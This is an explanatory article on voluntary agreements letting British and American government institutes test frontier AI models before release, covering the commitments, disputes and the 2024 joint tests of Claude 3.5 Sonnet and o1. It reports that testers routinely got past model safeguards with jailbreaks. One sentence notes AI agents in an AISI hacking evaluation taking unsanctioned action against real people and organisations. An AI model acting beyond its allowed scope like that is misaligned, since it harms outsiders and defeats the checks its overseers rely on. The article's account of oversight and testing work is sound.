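# What became of the agreements that let governments test AI models before release

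## What is a pre-deployment testing agreement?

A pre-deployment testing agreement is a voluntary arrangement in which an AI company lets a government body test a new model before customers can use it. Since 2023, leading AI companies have promised or signed such agreements, mainly with one body in Britain and one in the United States.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, went through the usual process. Before the launch, OpenAI gave Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) two versions of the model, one close to the public version and one that refused fewer dangerous requests. AISI had the model try to break into a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The model completed the task in one of ten attempts. CAISI found that the model was marginally better at hacking than an earlier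 OpenAI model, but saw no broad gain in the biological skills that worry national security officials. Neither institute had a vote on whether OpenAI released the model. OpenAI summarised both sets of findings in the safety document it published.

### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The companies that train these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called developers or labs. The set of frontier models changes fast. GPT-5.5 was one in April 2026, and by December the British testers had moved on to another OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

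Pre-deployment testing means testing of a model by people outside the developer before release. Private organizations do it as well as governments. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also brought in SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and Irregular, a security firm. An access agreement is a voluntary arrangement under which a developer lets a government institute test its models before release.

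An institute can do a lot of testing without an agreement. In July 2026 the British and American testers, UK AISI and CAISI, measured the hacking ability of Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI had already released, and published their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). An access agreement lets testers examine a model before its release, and often gives them a version that the public never sees.

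They want that version for capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do with few or no safeguards. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that make a released model refuse or block harmful requests. Testers who leave these on may end up measuring the safeguards instead of the model's skill. AISI's hardest hacking test, Zero Energy, is a capability evaluation that simulates the network of a fictional research company, without human defenders. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it. GPT-6.2 Astra, running with no safeguards, solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

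A safeguard evaluation measures how well a model's protections withstand attempts to get around them. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. In a February 2026 blog post, AISI described an automated technique that generates jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

A reassuring result from a test of a model's capabilities can't replace a test of its safeguards, or vice versa. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters off and found that it beat every human expert score on questions about biology and biosecurity. The model also tended to refuse detailed practical help with high-risk requests, but SecureBio did not systematically try to jailbreak it, so it could not say whether a determined user would get further. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "High" on its own scale and released it with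 an expanded set of safeguards. Whether that decision was sensible depends a lot on how well the safeguards work, which a test of hacking ability doesn't measure.

Most of these results reach the public in a system card, where the developer reports the tests run on a model, usually at release. Readers therefore see the company's summary of the government's findings unless the institute publishes its own account, as AISI did for GPT-5.5.

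### Why governments ask and developers agree

Early access gives a government some time to find out what a model can break, and to repair what it can, before attackers get the model on release day. In September 2026, a senior US official gave roughly this reason for wanting American agencies to see new models first. The White House wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with allies, Mint reported in *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* (2026).

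Governments also want to know how advanced the technology is without relying on what companies tell them. AISI describes its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. They need it, because even specialists have badly misjudged the pace of progress. For example, a model beat the Zero Energy test the first time AISI used it. Britain also has a diplomatic motive. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham went to the United Nations in September 2026 to pitch AISI for a leading role in AI safety and regulation, with Britain as an "honest broker" between other countries.

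Developers' motives take more guesswork, since companies rarely explain why they cooperate. The most respectable reason is access to government expertise. A lab can hire biologists and hackers, but it can't easily learn which weapons a government fears most, because governments classify that knowledge. For GPT-5.5, CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to check whether the model could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. Government testers also find ordinary faults. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work, linking to the British government's annual report for the figure.

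OpenAI has asked US policymakers to give the American center more money and support, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). This suggests that the company sees some benefit in the tests, though a cynic might say it would just rather have a friendly, better-funded tester than a regulator. Reputation probably matters too, since a system card showing that two governments have examined the product would help a lab sell to banks and ministries.

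Developers may also agree to testing in the hope of avoiding regulation, since a developer that cooperates can argue that a law would add nothing. This motive is only as strong as the threat of a law, because a lab gives up little by ending its cooperation with testers if no law is coming. The threat has been weak. AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it had no wish to mandate requirements for developers. President Trump settled in September 2026 for the White House Accord, a voluntary pledge in which six companies promised internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Hindustan Times article *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

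Access has drawbacks for the developer too. The developer gives outsiders an unreleased product, and the tests can go wrong. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its routine hacking evaluations had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

### The two institutes

Britain set up its institute around the time of the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Biden administration announced an American counterpart the same month. Both institutes have since changed names, as new governments took office with new priorities.

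| | UK institute | US center |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 |
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Later names | AI Security Institute (AISI), since February 2025 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), from June 2025; Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), since autumn 2026 |
| Parent department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Department of Commerce |
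| Present budget | About $80 million a year, going by the Associated Press ratio | $10 million a year |

The British budget of $80 million is an estimate, based on an American budget of $10 million and the Associated Press's report that this was about one-eighth of the British one. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and Business Standard called it the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since created similar organisations, often with British help.

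### Timeline

- **June 2023:** Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announces that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic will give Britain early or priority access to their models.
- **November 2023:** Britain founds the AI Safety Institute.
- **April 2024:** The British and American institutes announce a partnership to test models jointly (AISI's blog).
- **August 2024:** OpenAI and Anthropic sign agreements with the US institute.
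- **November and December 2024:** The two institutes publish joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.
- **May 2026:** The US center and developers renegotiate their agreements.
- **June 2026:** Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary, classified US government test of models' hacking ability.
- **September 2026:** Politico reports on the 24th that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies have tested them. Six US companies sign the White House Accord on the 29th.
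- **October 2026:** Trump announces a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy on the 4th. The Telegraph reports on the 11th that Washington has reversed its request about AISI, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).
- **December 1, 2026:** AISI publishes its Zero Energy results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Four tests of a lasting check

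An arrangement can run smoothly for years while depending entirely on goodwill. To tell a lasting check from a courtesy, it helps to ask four questions about the record and compare each answer with practice in an industry where the government can require compliance.

AISI has no legal power to demand a model from a developer, and Britain would need new legislation to give it one, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. A drug company, by contrast, breaks the law if it sells a new prescription drug in the United States without approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Refusing could still hurt a lab, which might lose a government contract or have to explain to customers why a rival's model had been through tests that its own had skipped. Evidence of such harm would come from what happened to labs that kept a model back. Anthropic, for example, did not give AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1, explaining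 that the model was available only to a set of US organisations, as Mint reported.

A bad result can have drastic consequences in aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new airliner design before passengers fly in it, and it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019. For AI models, the developer mostly decides what happens after a bad result. OpenAI decides under its own framework whether a model's hacking ability is "High" or "Critical", and what follows from either label. AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network from start to finish once it was inside. OpenAI rated the model "High" and released it. Short of a ban, a bad result could lead to a delay, a repaired safeguard or a narrower release. It will often be hard to tell whether the government's test led to any of these,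 because the developer runs its own tests at the same time and may have found the same fault.

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. US carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet those standards, so the regime is looser than the one for drugs, but a buyer can still look up how a car did. The GPT-5.5 system card is uneven by comparison, because it gives AISI's scores with margins of error but only a few sentences on CAISI's findings, with no numbers. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of how a model helps with a biological weapon would be useful to people trying to build one. But that is a much better reason to withhold the details of a test than its overall result, and it is no reason to keep the findings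 from a legislature.

A pre-deployment testing agreement can end without a vote of the legislature, so it may not survive a change of government or of commercial interest. By contrast, American drug makers have had to show the government that a new drug is safe before selling it since 1938, and no president of either party could drop that requirement without Congress. A lab in a close race may decide that testing takes too long, and a new administration may want the testers to do other work or want the country's models kept away from foreigners. In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to put British access in doubt. Access returned after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, when the US government reversed its position. No legislature voted on either decision.

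## What did the companies promise, and what did they sign?

Between June 2023 and August 2024, the leading developers made five sets of promises relevant to government testing. Politicians tended to describe these promises in stronger terms than the companies had agreed to, which led to a dispute in spring 2024 over whether the companies had broken them.

### The first promises

In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Rishi Sunak at Downing Street to discuss AI (Perrigo, 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). The next month, in his *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) announced that the three companies had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", which would help Britain build better tests and understand the technology's risks. Sunak had also allocated £100 million to an expert taskforce, the forerunner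 of AISI.

Sunak's wording left almost every practical matter open. Early access could mean two months before launch or two days. Priority access could come after launch, because a researcher given a large free allowance on a model already on sale would have priority over other customers. Sunak did not say which models the companies would share, whether the safeguards would be on or off, or how long the arrangement would last. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

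On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced a longer set of promises from seven companies: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). The White House published the eight commitments as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the first, the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming" of their models, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out how it fails and what harm it could do.

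None of the eight commitments gives a government access to a model. The companies promised to red-team every major new release within scope and to draw on independent experts, who could be a few biologists the company hired. They also promised to work toward "information sharing among companies and governments" about dangerous capabilities, and to publish a report on each significant new model, including the safety tests they had run. A government would therefore learn what a company chose to share about tests the company had run or paid for. System cards became the usual form for these reports. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists six that the company had released since it signed.

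The companies also limited which models their promises covered. The July commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a model exactly as capable as GPT-4 was exempt. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which a second group of companies signed in September 2023, instead covered models more powerful than the best one the same company had already produced. This was a sensible change, because most of the new signatories were never going to overtake OpenAI, and the July wording would have committed them to very little.

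In both versions, the companies say they intend the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force. Neither version has an end date, a procedure for leaving or a penalty.

### The Bletchley statement

At the Bletchley Park summit, companies and governments issued their first joint statement on government testing of AI models. Ten companies, ten countries and the European Union put their names to it on November 2, 2023. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China had signed the summit's general declaration but did not join the statement on testing.

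The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official text of the statement, uses soft language. The participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together to test the next generation of models. They acknowledged that someone should assess new models rigorously before and after deployment, and closed with a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice. The statement does not commit any company to hand over a model, before or after release.

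Governments took on a little more than the companies did. They recognised an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", but only for models developed within their own countries, and in line with their own laws. Most of the ten companies are American, so this wording gave the United States the lead role for most frontier models. The UK could claim that role for Google DeepMind's. The governments also recognised that a country where a model is only on sale keeps its responsibility to protect its own citizens, and they expected to work together and share results where they safely could. But the statement gave British testers no basis for demanding access to an unreleased American model.

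In the UK government's press release of the same day, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, Sunak instead called it "a historic agreement", "with governments and AI companies working together" to test models before and after release. He added that the companies should not mark their own homework. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic welcomed the new institute in the release, and Amodei hoped to be "partnering closely" with it, but neither mentioned handing over a model. Only Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, was critical. He called voluntary commitments good but thought they would not mean much without more accountability.

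### The first dispute over delivery

By February 2024 AISI had begun testing models, and Google had given it Gemini Ultra before release. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta wanted to know how long a test would take and what would happen if the testers found a risk, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. No policy prevented a company from releasing a model after a bad result.

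In late April Politico reported that most of the big developers had not given AISI access to their models before release. According to a summary in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Google DeepMind had given access, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful model then available to the public, without giving the institute any opportunity to test it first. Four people close to the matter told Politico that OpenAI and Meta had not let the institute see the new models they were about to launch.

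Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told Politico that "pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement," and said the company was working with the institute on how it might be done. Meta objected in principle, with its spokesperson arguing that an American company should have to comply only with American rules. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, complained about companies having to jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and named the US institute as Meta's main partner. The Center for AI Safety quotes nobody from OpenAI.

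People at the labs also worried that outsiders might leak trade secrets and that testing would slow their releases. Both fears are reasonable. An unreleased model is about the most valuable thing a lab owns, and a lab often keeps adjusting a model until shortly before launch. Testers then have to choose between an unfinished model and a very short look at the finished one.

Meta's objection is weaker than it sounds, because in April 2024 the British and American institutes had just agreed to work together on testing. They pledged to do so "seamlessly", according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. Developers would have a real grievance if thirty countries each demanded their own tests. Meta also had less excuse than its rivals for skipping tests before release, because it lets anyone download its models and can't recall them afterwards.

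Many people in Britain thought the companies had broken a promise. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, a notice of May 2024, describes a refusal of access as a breach of the agreement at Bletchley. Greg Clark, the committee's chairman, said the summit had resulted in an agreement that developers would submit new models to AISI. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their systems for testing before release, and that three had yet to do so. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* also names four developers (Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic) but dates their commitment to before the summit. AISI itself wrote in May 2024 only that the leading companies had "agreed to collaborate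 on safety evaluations".

These accounts can't all be right, and the published Bletchley statement supports only the last of them. Readers of the Center for AI Safety newsletter quickly noticed the problem. One suspected in the comments that the whole commitment was a misunderstanding passed from one journalist to the next. Another pointed to press accounts in which Sunak claimed that the companies had agreed to "deepen" the access they already gave his taskforce, and concluded that there had probably been some kind of handshake agreement. In that reader's view, the labs had violated the spirit of the agreement but had not broken any specific written commitment. The newsletter's writers then revised their opening paragraph to make the evidence clearer.

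The most plausible explanation is that the companies had an informal agreement with the British government, mainly because of how they responded when accused of breaking it. A company that had never made such a promise would normally say so, but Clark said that testing was hard, and Meta said that Britain was the wrong country to ask. The companies' commitments also differed. By Sunak's account, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed in June 2023 to "early or priority access", so he could fairly ask why they had not provided it, although they could argue that access to models already on sale counted as "priority" access. Meta was not part of the June announcement and had agreed at Bletchley only that collaboration on testing was important. A lab that had shared an unannounced model would have had good reason not to tell reporters, so some access may have gone unreported.

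In its full report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee calls the institute's reported difficulties "a major concern" if the reports are accurate. The MPs wanted the next government to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the developer's justification. Naming was about the strongest remedy available, because the institute could not compel developers to cooperate. That lack of power also worried the MPs, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*, by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. In June 2024 Anthropic gave the institute its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model to test before release. The threat of publicity may have helped, or the two sides may have solved the practical problems.

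### The Seoul commitments

The next summit opened in Seoul on May 21, 2024, less than a month after the Politico report. Sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates, made new promises there that were far more specific than the Bletchley statement about what a company must do internally. Each company would assess the risks of its frontier models before deploying them, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. According to the UK government's summary, the companies also agreed to "not develop or deploy" a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

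This was the first time the companies had collectively linked a test result to a release. But each company sets its own thresholds, picks its own tests and decides whether it has passed. A company could raise a threshold shortly before a model reached it and still comply with the text.

The text qualifies both of its commitments on outside testing. When a company assesses a risk, it should consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate". These might be carried out by, for example, independent evaluators, the company's "home government" or other bodies that this government considers suitable. A footnote defines the home government as that of the country where the company has its headquarters. Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders such as governments take part in assessing their models, so a company could meet this commitment by explaining that no outsiders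 take part.

The home-government wording gave AISI less than Sunak had announced a year earlier. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so under the Seoul text the British institute is one of the other bodies that the US government may or may not consider suitable. Few people made an issue of this at the time, because the two governments were on excellent terms about AI.

Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary promises were enough, given the trouble over access, and when it would push for mandatory ones. "The agreements reached in Seoul today speak for themselves," the ministry replied. More organisations had signed the commitments by February 2025, according to the update notes on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

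### The American agreements of August 2024

The US institute instead negotiated with companies one at a time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, revealed on X that his company was working on an agreement to provide the institute with early access to "our next foundation model" (quoted in PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access to Future Foundational AI*, 2024). On August 29, 2024, the institute announced that it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

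Under the announced terms, the institute would receive major new models from each company before their public release and keep access afterward. Continued access is useful because companies update their models and users find new ways to abuse them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported that the two sides would also collaborate on research into how to measure and reduce risks. The institute planned to work closely with AISI in London to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

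The agreements were progress compared with Bletchley because each company had signed its own, with a named counterpart, and had explicitly agreed to give access before release. They also produced results quickly. By February 2025, the British and American institutes had run capability evaluations on two models, o1-preview and o1, according to OpenAI.

Both agreements are memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written records of what two parties intend to do. Governments use them when they want something more formal than a verbal agreement, but unlike contracts, they don't normally create duties that a court would enforce. The partnerships with the two companies still took this form in May 2026, when a spokesperson told Axios that they "reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then the two sides had renegotiated the terms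 to suit a new administration.

The institute announced the agreements without publishing them, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic would have to give notice before withdrawing, or how much. American agencies' memoranda usually let either side withdraw with written notice, often about a month. The announcement also didn't include a minimum testing period, so it is unclear whether a company could deliver a model on a Friday, launch it on the Monday and still claim to have kept the agreement. It didn't define a "major" new model either, which matters when a company releases a dozen models and variants a year.

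The announcement also contained no duty to act on a result. The institute would offer feedback, and the company would decide what to do with it. In February 2025, OpenAI described two rules for its own releases. A committee of its board could delay a release until the company had resolved a safety concern, and the company's framework allowed it to deploy only models that it rated "medium" risk or lower with its safeguards in place. A worrying finding from the government could influence that committee, but OpenAI's executives and directors would decide how much weight to give it. By the time of GPT-5.5, the company was releasing models that it rated "High" for hacking.

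There were decent reasons to keep the terms loose. The institute was less than a year old, nobody knew how long a good test took, and a strict contract might have driven away the only two companies willing to sign. A small institute also depends on help from the developer's engineers, which a company can give grudgingly or generously whatever the contract says. But these reasons don't explain why the agreements were kept secret. The institute could have blacked out the confidential passages about security that they presumably include. Publishing the rest would have let Congress and the public see whether the companies had promised anything specific enough that they could later be shown to have broken it.

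The two companies had their own reasons to like a federal arrangement that summer. California's legislature was about to pass a bill that would have made developers assess and reduce catastrophic risks before release, and exposed them to lawsuits if they didn't. OpenAI opposed the bill. When Altman welcomed the agreement with the institute, he wrote that it was important for such testing to happen at the national level. California's governor vetoed the bill a month later.

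### The British arrangements

Britain's agreements are less well documented than the American ones. Sunak announced access in a speech, the Bletchley statement did not mention it, and AISI then worked out the details privately with each developer. AISI never announced signed agreements for this early access, as its American counterpart did in August 2024, and it has not published the terms on which it received the first models. So the public knows of no minimum testing time, notice period or duty to act on what the testers find.

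When AISI set out its approach to testing in February 2024, it described itself as a secondary check and said it was not responsible for companies' decisions about releasing the models it tested. This limited role suited the developers. If AISI had certified models as safe, companies would have had a much stronger reason to resist a test they might fail.

Britain has since published memoranda with developers, including one signed with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI that July. Both are explicitly not legally binding. They deal mostly with the use of AI in public services and the economy, and they mention the companies' existing work with AISI without setting conditions for access. Google DeepMind signed a memorandum with the institute in December 2025 that is more relevant to testing. Under it, the company shares models, data and ideas for joint safety research, for example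 on how to monitor a model's reasoning, but it isn't obliged to submit its next product for testing.

The informality of the agreements mattered less for enforcement than it might seem, because AISI could not have enforced a better-drafted memorandum either. But a published text could have settled arguments. The dispute of April 2024 would have been much shorter if the MPs, the journalists and the companies had all been able to read the same document.

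### The one legal duty

Companies did face one compulsory requirement in this period. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, three days before the Bletchley statement, required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their safety tests. The British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrongly wrote in their 2024 report that the American approach imposed requirements only on federal bodies and otherwise relied on voluntary commitments. That is true of most of the order, but the reporting duty applied to companies.

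A president can't normally impose duties on private companies by executive order, so Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry to assess the country's ability to defend itself. He told the Commerce Department to use this power within 90 days, and the department began doing so in January 2024.

The duty applied to any company that was developing or planning to develop a sufficiently powerful model. Officials needed a measure of power that they could apply before a model existed, so they used the amount of computation in its training. The provisional threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as additions or multiplications. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, because a much smaller model might help someone design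 a pathogen.

A company above the line had to report three kinds of information. The first was its training plans and how it protected the training process from sophisticated attackers. The second was who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how the company guarded them against theft. The third was the results of its red-team tests and what it had done to make the model safer. Until the government published its own guidance on red-teaming, this third kind covered any tests the company had run on biological weapons, hacking, influence over real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself.

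The threshold was high enough that GPT-4, the leading model when Biden signed the order, took only about a fifth as much computation, according to outside researchers' estimates. The reporting duty therefore applied at first mostly to models that companies were still planning or training. The government intended this because it wanted to hear about the next generation of models before they arrived. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but it never finished the rule.

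Under the order, the government received only reports from companies, which had little to report if they had not tested much. Officials could not demand the model, run their own tests or delay a launch. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic offered much more, because the institute's own staff could examine the model and look for things the company had missed. It made sense for the government to want both, and to use the company's reports to decide where its own testers should look.

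Anyone who wilfully ignored a demand for information under the Defense Production Act risked up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000, a trivial sum for an AI lab. A company that abandoned its memorandum with the institute faced no known legal penalty. Yet the reporting duty ended first, while the two voluntary agreements continued. The duty rested on an executive order, which any president can revoke without asking Congress, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

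## How does a government test an unreleased model?

A government institute gets a version of the unreleased model from the developer and gives it hundreds of tasks. The testers compare its scores with those of human experts and older models, then report their findings to the developer before the launch. In two technical reports from late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), describe in unusual detail how they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

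### Getting the model

An institute has to choose which models to test. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or beat the best existing ones. Testers usually connect to the developer's computers, send the model text and get text back, much as a paying customer does. They don't normally hold a copy of the model.

How much testers can learn this way depends on which version of the model they can access. AISI had already tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, inferred that AISI had received only the shallowest kind of access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything better. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. The inference is weak, since companies leave things out of their documents for many reasons. But shallow access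 is a reasonable worry, because users have months to get past refusals that may have stopped the testers.

OpenAI supplied a version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for the public release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that this version also had problems calling software tools and formatting its answers. The testers rewrote their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from its errors. They warned that a version of o1 that used tools better might have scored higher.

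The institutes had access to each model for a "limited period" and did not say how many days that was. The short time affected the results. AISI wrote that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's hacking ability and that it would have learned more with more time. In both reports, the institutes said they expected the public to discover techniques they had missed.

### Setting the tasks

The simplest kind of test is an exam. To assess biological skills, US AISI used five parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. These parts contain more than 1,100 questions on tasks such as interpreting DNA sequences and finding the mistake in a laboratory procedure. For two of the parts, the model could write and run programs with standard biology software, because the human experts who had taken the same exam had also used tools for them.

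The institutes tested hacking with capture-the-flag challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Exams measure hacking poorly because it requires trying things and reacting to what happens. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the testers hide a string of characters, the flag, in a computer system, and the model has to break in to read it. AISI kept its instructions short. In one prompt, it gave the model the address where the flag was hidden and asked whether the model could find it.

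A language model only produces text, so the testers connect it to a computer. Their software sends the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replies with reasoning and a command. The software runs that command on an isolated machine, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model for its next command. The loop continues until the model submits the right flag or runs out of turns. US AISI allowed 100 messages per attempt.

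Many things unrelated to the model's skill can go wrong in this loop, so the testers did a practice run first. In their report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) say that staff ran the model on separate practice tasks, read the results by hand and fixed whatever had held it back before running the full test. After the full test, AISI still found that one of its tools had been timing out and that the prompts had left out the name of the machine to attack, and it fixed both problems. It also gave the model credit for flags it had found but submitted in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. For o1, the institutes found enough problems after the full test that they repeated the whole process, starting with the practice tasks.

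AISI also wanted to know how much help a model needed when it failed. On a few tasks, its experts gave Sonnet hints, such as a description of the weakness it had overlooked, to see whether it could do the rest. They could also step in halfway, correct a command and let the model continue. This is slow, but a criminal using an AI model would probably also give it hints and corrections.

The institutes scored most of the hacking challenges by Pass@10, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in ten attempts. This measure is generous, since a model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent try has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten. It also makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again. On the American hacking challenges, o1 succeeded in 34.5% of individual attempts but solved 45% of the tasks at least once.

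### Comparing the scores

The testers compared the models' scores with human results, since a score of 45% means little on its own. For biology, US AISI had results from experts with PhD-level training. The experts could skip questions but the models could not, so the testers gave the experts partial credit for each skipped question, equal to the chance of guessing it right. For the American hacking challenges, the testers knew how long the first human team to solve each one in competition had taken, which ranged from two minutes to about 25 hours.

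AISI had experts rate the difficulty of its own challenges on a scale that runs from no skill to the skill of a well-resourced nation state. Most were at or below the level of an "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience. None tested the skills of a nation state, so the government could not have used the suite to find out whether a model was as good as a foreign intelligence service.

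Testers also compare a new model with older ones. If a model already on sale can do something dangerous, a new one that does it equally well adds little risk. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its predecessor and with OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet. The testers had tuned their software to the two Sonnet models, which may have inflated the new one's results. They did this deliberately because they would rather overestimate an increase in dangerous skills than miss it.

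### What the joint tests of 2024 found

The institutes tested both models on biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and also tested Sonnet's safeguards. AISI's early plans had been broader, and UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* included the effects of AI on individuals and society. The scores below come from the technical reports and the institutes' two summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

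| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best older model | o1 | Best older model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking, 40 public challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, non-expert level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, apprentice level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (US) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

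Neither model seemed much more dangerous than earlier ones. In biology, Sonnet did clearly worse than the human experts on cloning, laboratory procedures and reading figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it had software to help. The o1 model mostly performed about as well as the older models. Its one new strength was cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could. It solved one of these, which had taken the first human team 42 minutes, in all ten attempts.

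Most of the gaps in the table are small for tests of this size. The American hacking test has 40 tasks, so o1's lead of ten percentage points amounts to four tasks. The institutes give each score a standard error of about eight points. Sonnet's apprentice-level score rose from 36% in the November report to 46% in the December one, although the model was the same. AISI counted 14 tasks at that level in November and 13 in December, so a single task moves the score by seven or eight points. The December report's summary gives o1's apprentice score as 46%, but the detailed results and the institutes' web page both give 36%, which is probably right.

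The worst results were on safeguards. When US AISI tried publicly available jailbreaks on Sonnet, the model in most cases answered requests it should have refused. AISI also routinely got around the safeguards, using both public and private jailbreaks. Both institutes said that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. They also noted that they had tested only the protections built into the model, and that a developer may have others, such as monitoring customers' accounts.

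The institutes gave their findings to each developer before release but published their reports afterward. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on October 22, 2024, and the institutes published their report 28 days later, on November 19. OpenAI released o1 on December 5, and the report followed 13 days later, on December 18. Before the institutes published, Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* and OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) stated that the institutes had tested the models, but the o1 card did not include the institutes' results. AISI did not publish its biology findings on either model.

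Both reports open with a disclaimer that readers should not take the results as a sign of whether the model "is safe or appropriate for release". The institutes called their findings preliminary and said they had spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may understate what the models could do with more time and money.

### From puzzles to whole networks

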